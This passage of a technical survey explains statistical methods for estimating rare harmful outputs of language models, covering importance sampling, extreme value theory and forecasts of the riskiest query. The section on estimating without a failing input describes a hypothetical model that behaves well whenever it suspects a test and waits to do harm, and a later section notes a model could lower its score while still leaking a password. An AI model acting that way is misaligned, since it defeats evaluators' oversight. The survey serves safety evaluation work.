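*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested both kinds of sampling on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). A smaller language model scored each reply on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

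They first took one greedy reply per query, generated by always picking the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 replies per query at random.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

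The ranking of models by harmfulness can depend on the number of replies sampled. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more queries after about 1,000 replies each.

The increase from 1.6% to 74.0% reflects two changes, because the replies in the second column are random and there are more of them. The second column counts a query if at least one of its 10,000 replies is harmful, so the figure does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B is harmful 74% of the time.

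A count like this is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe queries would have at least one flag. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that. Even if all of Olmo's flags were mistakes, spread evenly over the queries, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, mistakes would produce flags on 18% of queries for Llama-3.1-8B, leaving most of the 74% unexplained. The judge could still err more often on Llama's replies than on Olmo's.

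### How well importance sampling matched

For each query, Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 replies from a proposal, a modified version of the target that complies with harmful requests more often. Most estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs are enough to estimate risks around 1 in 10,000.

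They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The evidence is strongest for risks well above 1 in 10,000, because the reference is itself a sample of 10,000 replies. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the sample will contain one harmful reply on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with the reference is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. Even with ten harmful replies, the interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

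Angell and colleagues also excluded queries whose reference was zero. For Olmo-3-7B, that removes about 82% of the queries and leaves about 56. The references for the remaining queries tend to be too high. If a query's true risk is 1 in 100,000, it stays in the comparison only when at least one harmful reply turns up, and its reference is then at least ten times the true risk. The comparison does not measure how the method performs on the excluded queries, where it is most needed.

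Taking a few of the queries with the lowest estimates and sampling a million plain replies to each would extend the evidence using little compute. This would show whether importance sampling had missed a common kind of failure on those queries.

### Rewording a query

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 queries 25 times without trying to make them more effective. The estimated risk often changed by orders of magnitude. Under the most harmful rewording, Llama-3.1-8B's risk rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28% for one question about spreading prejudice, and Phi-4's rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15% for another question.

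The high estimates are more credible than the low ones because plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies quickly, as those estimates implied. A risk of 5 in a trillion is too small to check by plain sampling, and a proposal that misses the main kind of failure would also give an estimate that low. Some of the reported jumps may therefore be too large. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also exaggerates the increase somewhat.

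Still, the risk of a single phrasing is a poor estimate of a question's overall risk. If one rewording in 25 has a risk of 28% and the others have none, the average is 1.1%, about 86,000 times the estimate for the original wording. Sampling one reply to each of many phrasings estimates that average better than sampling many replies to one phrasing, and the same applies to an average over users. Estimates for many queries can also be used to forecast the risk of queries not yet seen, which is a separate extrapolation problem.

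### Access, judges and longer replies

Importance sampling of this kind requires the target model's token probabilities and enough access to its parameters to modify the model. The developer has both, but an outside evaluator of a closed model usually has neither, so they have to rely on plain sampling.

The automated judge can also be wrong. Harmful replies that it misses lower the estimate, just as they do in plain sampling. False alarms are rarer than in plain sampling because the proposal produces fewer harmless replies, but each one raises the estimate more. With the balanced proposal above, a harmless reply has a weight of 2, so one false alarm among 1,000 replies adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true risk. Someone should read every flagged reply with a large weight before reporting the result, and there will usually be few of them.

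The study covered single replies from fairly small models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give a formula for models that do, in which the weight includes the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. They did not test it. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the weights could vary far more than in their experiments.

### Searching for rare inputs

The rewordings show that harm can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this case. They fed random strings of tokens to language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used 4.3 billion model runs to establish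 these reference values, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000.

One group of methods uses importance sampling, with a search that favours inputs likely to produce the chosen token. Another uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The best of these methods splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs this gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

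Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test and found a weakness in how Wu and Hilton had scored it. Many estimates were exactly zero, where the scoring rule has no finite value, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because the search never found a suitable input. The recombination method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. It treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

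Parulekar and Liu's own method, splitting, moves towards the rare event in stages. A probability of 1 in 100 million, for example, can be split into eight stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The method samples activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. Recombination scored better when the scoring rule heavily penalized underestimates, as a cautious evaluator might want.

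Small differences between methods in the extreme tail mean little here. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits on average, so the reference estimate has a relative error of 48%.

### Estimating without a failing input

Importance sampling still has to find harmful outputs, or inputs that cause them. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to remove that requirement. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) starts with a model that any search might fail to catch, because it behaves well whenever it suspects a test and waits for an opportunity to do serious harm. If the model rarely mistakes a test for real use, testers may never see it fail. But it would still be more likely to fail than a harmless model, and an estimate that detected this difference could be useful even if it was inaccurate.

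The proposal is to calculate the probability from the network's structure. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophic output, but about three million runs are enough to see each condition once. By the arithmetic above, a precise estimate would take a few hundred times as many runs, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

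This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one unusual input triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The method therefore needs an account of how the network works that is good enough to reveal such connections. The Center expects this account to be a formal object for an algorithm to use, possibly as large as the network and unreadable to people.

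Wu and Hilton give a case where calculation clearly works better than search. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

The Center's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computation. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

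### Results on random networks

In 2024 the Center acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. Its clearest success since then is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network that alternates between taking weighted sums of its inputs and applying a fixed non-linear function. The study used untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

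The algorithm estimates a network's average output, or the probability that the output exceeds a threshold, without running any inputs through the network. It starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, along with further statistics that describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. It then uses the results at the last layer to make the estimate.

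For average outputs, Wu and colleagues report a gain over sampling of around 1,000 times in networks with two hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 times in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of their method did worse than sampling.

For rare events with probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% using as much computation as 5,695 plain samples. Plain sampling would need about six million samples to match that. With only 5,695, its relative error would be above the 100% that comes from always guessing zero, because the expected number of hits is below one.

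This shows that the probability of a failure can be estimated without an input that causes it, but the networks involved were very unlike a deployed assistant. The good guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, whereas the failures of interest depend on structure that a network acquires in training. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem.

### Objections to the proposal

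The Center itself has published several of the main objections. One is that methods that describe each layer separately lose track of how the network computed a value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks whether the answers match. They always match, so the true probability of a match is 1. A method that cannot follow the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and returns 0.5.

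Describing all layers together creates a problem whichever activations the description allows. If it allows only those that some real input could produce, a positive estimate requires that a failing input exists. When it is too hard to tell whether one exists, the method generally has to return zero, even if a small positive probability would be the reasonable guess. If the description also allows impossible activations, a network that checks its own consistency could make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. The Center hopes to avoid both problems by using summary statistics that need not correspond to any actual distribution.

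Complexity theory also poses a general barrier, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient function is at least NP-hard. There is probably no fast method that works for every network, so the Center pursues a narrower goal. Training produced the network's dangerous behaviour with limited computation, so a parallel process that follows the training might collect enough information to detect it. This argument gives some reason for hope, but nobody has yet done this for a trained language model.

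The proposal also needs an automatic detector to define which outputs count as catastrophic. If a capable model can cause harm that the detector cannot recognise, the estimate can be very low even though the model is dangerous. Human review of flagged outputs cannot solve this form of the judge problem, because the harmful outputs the detector misses are never flagged.

Finally, the estimate applies only to the input distribution used to calculate it. The Center gives the example of a model that produces harmful outputs only when it receives an input its testers do not know about or cannot produce. A simpler difficulty is that the inputs in ordinary use are available only through examples, such as chat logs, while the algorithm for random networks starts from a distribution with an exact formula. Wu and colleagues say that extending such methods to work from examples alone is another open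 problem.

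## Extrapolating beyond the losses observed

To estimate from a test of 1,000 queries how bad the worst of a million will be, an evaluator has to extrapolate from how quickly the highest values in the test become rarer as they increase. This assumes that the pattern continues above the highest value observed. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such patterns, and insurers have long used it to plan for claims larger than any they have paid.

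### The largest of many losses

The largest of n independent losses, M, is at most x only if every loss is at most x, so

P(M ≤ x) = P(L ≤ x)ⁿ.

Suppose the losses are exponential with mean 1, so that P(L > x) = e⁻ˣ. The largest of n losses is then typically close to log n, which is about 6.9 for a thousand losses and 13.8 for a million. If instead P(L > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, the largest is typically close to √n, which is about 32 for a thousand losses and 1,000 for a million. A thousandfold increase in use, from a thousand losses to a million, therefore doubles the typical worst loss in the first case and multiplies it by about 32 in the second.

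Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko showed that if the distribution of M, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must be one of three. The Gumbel distribution arises from light tails such as the exponential. The Fréchet distribution arises from heavy tails, where the probability of a loss above x falls only as a power of x. The Weibull distribution arises from many loss distributions that have an upper limit. The tail index ξ is zero for Gumbel, positive for Fréchet and negative for Weibull. In the example with 1/x², ξ is 0.5.

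The theorem applies only to distributions with a reasonably smooth tail. The medication assistant's losses can only be 0, 1, 10 or 100, so the largest loss in a large enough sample is 100, and there are no larger losses to extrapolate to.

### Losses above a threshold

Taking only the largest loss wastes most of the data. The usual alternative keeps every loss above a high threshold u and studies the excess L − u. For most smooth distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

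P(L − u > x | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The tail index ξ is the same as for the maxima, and σ is a scale parameter. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ). When ξ is below zero, no loss can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

If a share ζ of all losses exceeds u, multiplying by ζ gives the probability of any loss above the threshold. Setting this probability to 1 − α and solving for the loss gives

VaR(α) = u + (σ/ξ) × [ ((1 − α)/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1 ].

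The formula for ES follows from a useful property of the generalised Pareto distribution. If it holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). The mean excess is the scale divided by 1 − ξ, so taking VaR as the new threshold gives

ES(α) = VaR(α) + [ σ + ξ(VaR(α) − u) ] / (1 − ξ).

This requires ξ below 1. At 1 or above, the mean of the fitted tail is infinite, and so is ES at every level. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) gives equivalent formulas with 1/ξ as the tail parameter and σ/ξ as the scale, though one of its VaR formulas contains a misprint.

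As an invented case, take a threshold of 10 that 1% of losses exceed, and a scale of 5.

| Tail index | ES at 99% | ES at 99.9% | VaR at 99.99% | ES at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 26.5 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 48 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 18.3 | 49.8 | 76 | 129 |
| 0.6 | 22.5 | 84.6 | 134 | 332 |

Raising the tail index ξ from 0.2 to 0.6 raises ES by less than 40% at the 99% level, where there are data, but more than fivefold at 99.99%. The forecast far out in the tail therefore depends mostly on ξ, which is hard to estimate. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k. In this example, a test of 10,000 replies leaves 100 losses above the threshold, so an estimate of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.44. With the scale σ held at 5, ES at 99.99% could then be anything from 35 to about 150. The true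 range is somewhat narrower, because σ tends to be underestimated when ξ is overestimated.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold leaves more losses to fit, but the generalised Pareto approximation may not hold there, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. Charpentier and Flachaire warn that real distributions may follow a Pareto tail only above about the 99.9% level, where a sample of 10,000 has ten losses.

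The evaluator can use the stability property to partly check the approximation. If the approximation holds at one threshold, refitting at higher ones should give roughly the same ξ, so the evaluator can plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. With few losses, the estimates vary even when the approximation holds, and it can be hard to tell a trend from noise.

Hill's estimator, a popular shortcut, averages log(L/u) over the losses above u. It assumes an exact power law, and Charpentier and Flachaire consider it dangerous when the power law is only approximate, because a threshold that is too low can bias the estimate substantially. In their simulations with 1,000 observations, the generalised Pareto fit did better but had a very wide confidence interval. I would still prefer that fit, because the narrow interval from Hill's estimator is misleading.

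### Forecasting the riskiest query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to query risk. It uses a test of m queries to estimate the risk of the riskiest query among a much larger number, n, in deployment. Query risk suits this purpose because it is informative even when no test reply is harmful. For example, a query with a risk of 1 in 1,000 is more concerning than one with a risk of 1 in a billion, even if neither produced a harmful reply in the test.

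Query risk cannot exceed 1, so a straight line through the risks themselves would soon give impossible values. Jones and colleagues first transform each risk r into a score:

s = −log(−log r)

The score runs from minus infinity at r = 0 to plus infinity at r = 1. They assume that the upper tail of the scores is of the Gumbel type, in which case the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

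log P(score > s) ≈ a × s + b, with a below zero

The method fits the line by least squares to the ten highest test scores, then extends it to the point where the share is 1/n. The score at that point is s = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a risk.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a risk r of 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of 0.001. These two points are enough to draw the line. Under the transform, −log r shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75.

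| Number of queries | −log r of the riskiest | Risk of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.054 |

Extrapolating the tenfold growth in risk between the first two rows would have given a risk of 1 for a million queries. So the choice of transform matters a great deal, and the argument for this one is heuristic. Jones and colleagues compare searching through more queries to training a model for longer, where the log-loss often falls as a power of the amount of training. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but it still has to be tested on data.

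The fit is also noisy because it uses only ten points. Even if the true tail is exactly straight, the standard error of the fitted slope is roughly √(2/10), or 45%, of its value. If the risk at 1,000 queries is held fixed, slopes within one standard error of the fitted value give forecasts for a million queries from 0.02 to 0.24.

The same line gives two other estimates. The first is the share of queries with a risk above some level. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million has a risk above 10%. The second is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. Among a million queries, the riskiest thousand each have a risk of at least 0.1%, so the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful reply is at least 63%.

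### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they extrapolated from a normal distribution fitted to all the test-set scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log r.

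| Measure | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, riskiest query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, frequency of risky queries | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. An evaluator with only one forecast cannot tell which group that forecast belongs to.

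Larger test sets reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, the baseline was slightly more accurate. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth, which may be too far from the extreme tail for the theory to apply.

The lower share of underestimates is good for safety, but it comes from a bias towards forecasts that are too high. This bias somewhat hurt the results of another experiment, which used the forecasts to predict whether a cheap or an expensive model would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Where the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, they were correct 79% of the time.

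Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a one-line answer about a gas, because a computer can calculate it without sampling. The model could give the same information in many other words, so the true query risks are higher. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but errors measured this way are bound to look small when the risks are already close to 1. They also reported an absolute error of 0.17, which is large for a probability. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest risk would pass 50%.

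Importance sampling could give better estimates of each query's risk, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining it with this method. In their own forecast for new queries, they estimate the share F(t) of queries with a risk of at most t directly from the test set, without extrapolating. They then compute the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t as 1 − F(t)ⁿ. This predicted well when they split 7,725 reworded queries at random, 30% for the test and 70% for deployment. This split favoured the method, because rewordings of almost every original question landed in both parts. If no test query exceeds t, the formula gives a chance of zero however large n is.

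### When deployment contains something the test lacks

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only the difference in the number of queries. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial. They also acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new purposes for it.

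Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind with a 50% risk, and all other queries follow the line in the example above. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous kind, and the forecast for a million queries is then 0.054. But the million will include about 100 dangerous queries, which will produce about 50 harmful replies.

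*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three parts. The first comes from noise in the ten highest scores, which pushes the forecast up on average with the usual method. The second comes from a tail that isn't exponential, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The third comes from a rare kind of input that appears only in deployment, and it always makes the forecast too low.

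Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word as the risk. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the upward bias that Jones and colleagues found on machine-written queries as a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance while the risk of their riskiest queries differs without limit, if the deployment is large enough.

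### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

Fitting the line differently will not help if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks randomly into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and measure how far the deployment scores lie from it. They then adjust the model to reduce that distance.

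A model could satisfy this objective by becoming predictably dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest risk rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore adjusts a score only if doing so would lower it, and a further penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

The first experiment is a game in which a small language model must not reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts are strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. In the second experiment, an agent crosses a grid whose layout varies, and rare layouts are full of traps. The risk is how much worse the agent does than it would on the best possible route.

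| On tasks held out from training | Forecastability training | Training only to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Password game: squared forecast error divided by | about 60 | less than 6 |
| Password game: fall in the highest leak probability | about 40 orders of magnitude | about 40 orders of magnitude |
| Grid: squared forecast error divided by | 14 | 15 |
| Grid: worst result divided by | 3.5 | 2.6 |

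In the password game, risk itself fell about as much as it did under direct training. On the grid, it fell somewhat more. Because the errors are squared, a 60-fold reduction means the typical error shrank about eightfold. I find the password result less useful than it looks, because once the leak probability has fallen by 40 orders of magnitude, it hardly matters whether the forecast of it is exact.

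A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible is closer to what an evaluator would need. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. The highest leak probability fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average. In earlier attempts on the WildChat prompts, both forecastability training and direct risk training had ruined the models' replies.

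The model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

The method still needs examples of the rare inputs. Its deployment-sized training sets include the strong attacks and trapped layouts, and the held-out sets contain the same kinds of task. The method could save effort for a developer who has to make many forecasts from small tests, but it gives no assurance about a kind of failure absent from training.

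### False positives in estimates of tail shape

An evaluator might also compare the tail indices of two models. If the models have the same mean loss and the same ES at a moderate level, a higher ξ would suggest that one is more dangerous further into the tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, looked for such a pair among four open-weight models. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, and the Detoxify classifier gave each completion a probability of being toxic.

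Before the main runs, Zhou wrote down the rules for when a difference in ξ between two models counts. The models must have practically equal means and practically equal ES at 90%. Each must have at least 500 scores above the threshold, the generalised Pareto distribution must pass a standard test of fit, and ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points. The difference in ξ must also be larger than 0.10, with confidence intervals that do not overlap.

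No pair passed, and without the rules several intermediate results would have looked like discoveries. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. Only 100 scores lay above the threshold, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, almost as large as the difference itself. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed the test of fit, so a good fit is not evidence that the sample is large enough.

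Later, at the 97% threshold, one pair of models showed a difference of 0.139 and met every condition except stability. The pair did not meet all of those conditions at any of the other four thresholds Zhou tried. Someone who had looked only at 97%, or had tried all five and reported the best, would have published a difference that came from the choice of threshold.

The sample needed to detect a difference Δ in the tail index with 80% power is at least

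k ≈ 15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

scores above the threshold for each model. For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near zero this is 1,570, or 31,400 prompts with a threshold at 95%. For Δ = 0.05 it is 125,600 prompts. Zhou's full set of rules is stricter than the test behind this formula. In simulations with 1,570 scores above the threshold, it detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time and needed a difference of about 0.15 to reach 80%.

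The negative result is therefore weak. Only one of the six pairs was similar enough in mean and ES to compare, and its difference of 0.095 fell just short of the limit. The final comparison also used a 99% threshold that Zhou chose after seeing the data, and about 300 scores per model lie above it, fewer than the required 500. The study shows that a tail index can easily mislead, but it doesn't establish whether these models' tails differ.

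### Bounded judge scores

Another of Zhou's false positives came from the toxicity probabilities used as scores, which cannot exceed 1. At the 95% threshold, they gave tail indices between 0.91 and 1.21, but an index above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a bounded score. At the 99% threshold, the index for one model, Mistral-Nemo, was −1.01, which describes excesses spread evenly up to a hard limit.

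Both readings come from the shape of the scale. Most completions score near zero (the mean was about 0.003 for one model), so the scores just above the 95% threshold span a wide range of ratios and look like a heavy tail. Higher scores bunch together near the maximum of 1; for Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores above the 99% threshold were above 0.9. The logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), removes this upper limit. After the transform, the indices at the 99% threshold ranged from −0.18 to about zero, and the generalised Pareto distribution fitted the scores from all four models.

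Transforming a judge's scores cannot recover distinctions that were missing from them. Detoxify's scores for a violent threat in a story, a rant about football and a quoted argument between passengers were within 0.003 of each other. The fitted tail describes the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. To extrapolate harm, the evaluator needs a severity scale that keeps rising as the harm gets worse.

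Evaluators who fit the tail on a transformed scale also have to convert the results back to the original scale. They can convert VaR directly, but have to compute ES from the converted losses, for example by simulating from the fitted tail, converting each value back and averaging.

The generalised Pareto distribution can also fit unbounded scores poorly. When Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable they were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit, the distribution failed the test of fit for every model.

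### Mixtures of users

Different users can account for most of the losses in different parts of the tail. In *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, Gupta and Deo (2026) present a method for simulating extreme events from limited data and warn that it may fail when this happens.

In an invented example, 99% of users have exponential losses with a mean of 1 and 1% have exponential losses with a mean of 10. Both groups have a tail index of zero.

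| Threshold | Share of losses above it | Share of those from the 1% group | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 13% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 48% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.37% | 99% | 9.9 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 100% | 10.0 |

An evaluator who has seen only the first group would estimate ES at 99.99% to be about 10, but the true value is 56. An evaluator who sets the threshold between 3 and 5 sees the mean excess rise steeply, as it does for a heavy tail, and estimates a positive tail index although neither group has one. That fit overstates the risk if extrapolated far enough. The data show the tail that matters only above a threshold of about 10, and a test of 10,000 losses has about 37 above that threshold.

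The medication assistant is a more extreme case, with losses of at least 1 in 1% of replies, at least 10 in 0.1% and at least 100 in 0.01%. These points lie exactly on the power law P(L ≥ x) = 0.01/x, which has a tail index of 1 and an infinite ES. Extending that law would predict a loss of at least 1,000 in one reply in 100,000, although no user in the example can suffer a loss of more than 100. If the losses are replaced with their severity grades of 1, 2 and 3, the same probabilities lie on an exponential curve, which has a tail index of zero. The apparent tail comes from the shares of the three kinds of user and the numbers chosen for the severity scale.

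If the logs record the type of user, the evaluator can fit a tail to each group's losses and combine the tails, weighting each by its group's share of deployment. Each fit then uses fewer losses, and the smallest group often determines the result.

### Checks before relying on a fitted tail

These checks are cheap compared with the test itself. The first two belong before the data come in.

1. Fix the threshold rule, the severity scale and the sample size in advance. Use the formula for k above if the aim is to compare two tail indices, and allow for more than it gives.
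2. Make sure the scale has room at the top. If the score has a ceiling, transform it, and if many cases share the highest grade, report exceedance probabilities instead of fitting a tail.
3. Count the losses above the threshold and give the standard error of ξ. With fewer than about 100, the forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more a hundredfold beyond the threshold.
4. Plot ξ, with its interval, over a range of thresholds. Report the whole plot, including the thresholds that spoil the result.
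5. Test the fit, and treat a pass as necessary only.
6. List the kinds of user and query among the highest cases. If they change as the threshold rises, a single curve is probably describing a mixture.
7. Try the forecast on data already in hand. With 100,000 scored queries, fit the tail to 1,000 of them, forecast the highest of the rest, and repeat with other subsets. The spread of the errors is a better guide to accuracy than the formula's standard error, though it cannot reveal a kind of query missing from all 100,000.
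8. State how far the forecast goes beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested up to three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has yet checked a forecast at that scale.

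## Bounding the tail when conditions cannot be identified

If the medication assistant's logs never record whether a user is frail, collecting more logs does not help. ES at 99.9% is 19 if 1% of users are frail, and 55 if 5% are frail and there are correspondingly fewer supervised users, but the logs look the same in both cases.

The evaluator can still report an identification interval, the range of values of a risk measure that would remain compatible with the data and the stated assumptions even with unlimited data of the same kind. A confidence interval, by contrast, allows for sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) separated the two in simulations where some outcomes were missing and losses ran from 0 to 1. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, the total width of the interval for ES fell from 0.61 to 0.15, while the part due to missing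 outcomes stayed at 0.095.

The width of an identification interval depends on the evaluator's assumptions. Weak assumptions are easy to defend but give wide intervals.

### Bounds from the mean and standard deviation

A developer might publish only the mean and standard deviation (sd) of its harm scores. These two numbers limit ES whatever the shape of the distribution. Split the cases into the worst 1 − α share, whose average loss is ES, and the rest, whose average loss is m. The overall mean is (1 − α) × ES + α × m, so

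ES − mean = α × (ES − m).

The variance of all the losses is at least the variance between the two groups, which is α(1 − α)(ES − m)². Substituting the first equation into this and solving for ES gives

ES(α) ≤ mean + sd × √(α/(1 − α)).

The two sides are equal when every loss in the worst share is the same and every loss in the rest is the same.

For the medication assistant, the mean is 0.028 and the standard deviation is 1.05. At the 99.9% level, the square root in the bound is 31.6, so ES is at most about 33. The true value is 19.

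If losses cannot be negative, the mean alone gives another limit on ES. The worst 1 − α share of outcomes cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so ES is at most mean/(1 − α). Both limits hold, so the evaluator can use the smaller one.

| Level | True ES | Limit from mean and sd | Limit from mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.8 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| 99.9% | 19 | 33 | 28 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 105 | 280 |

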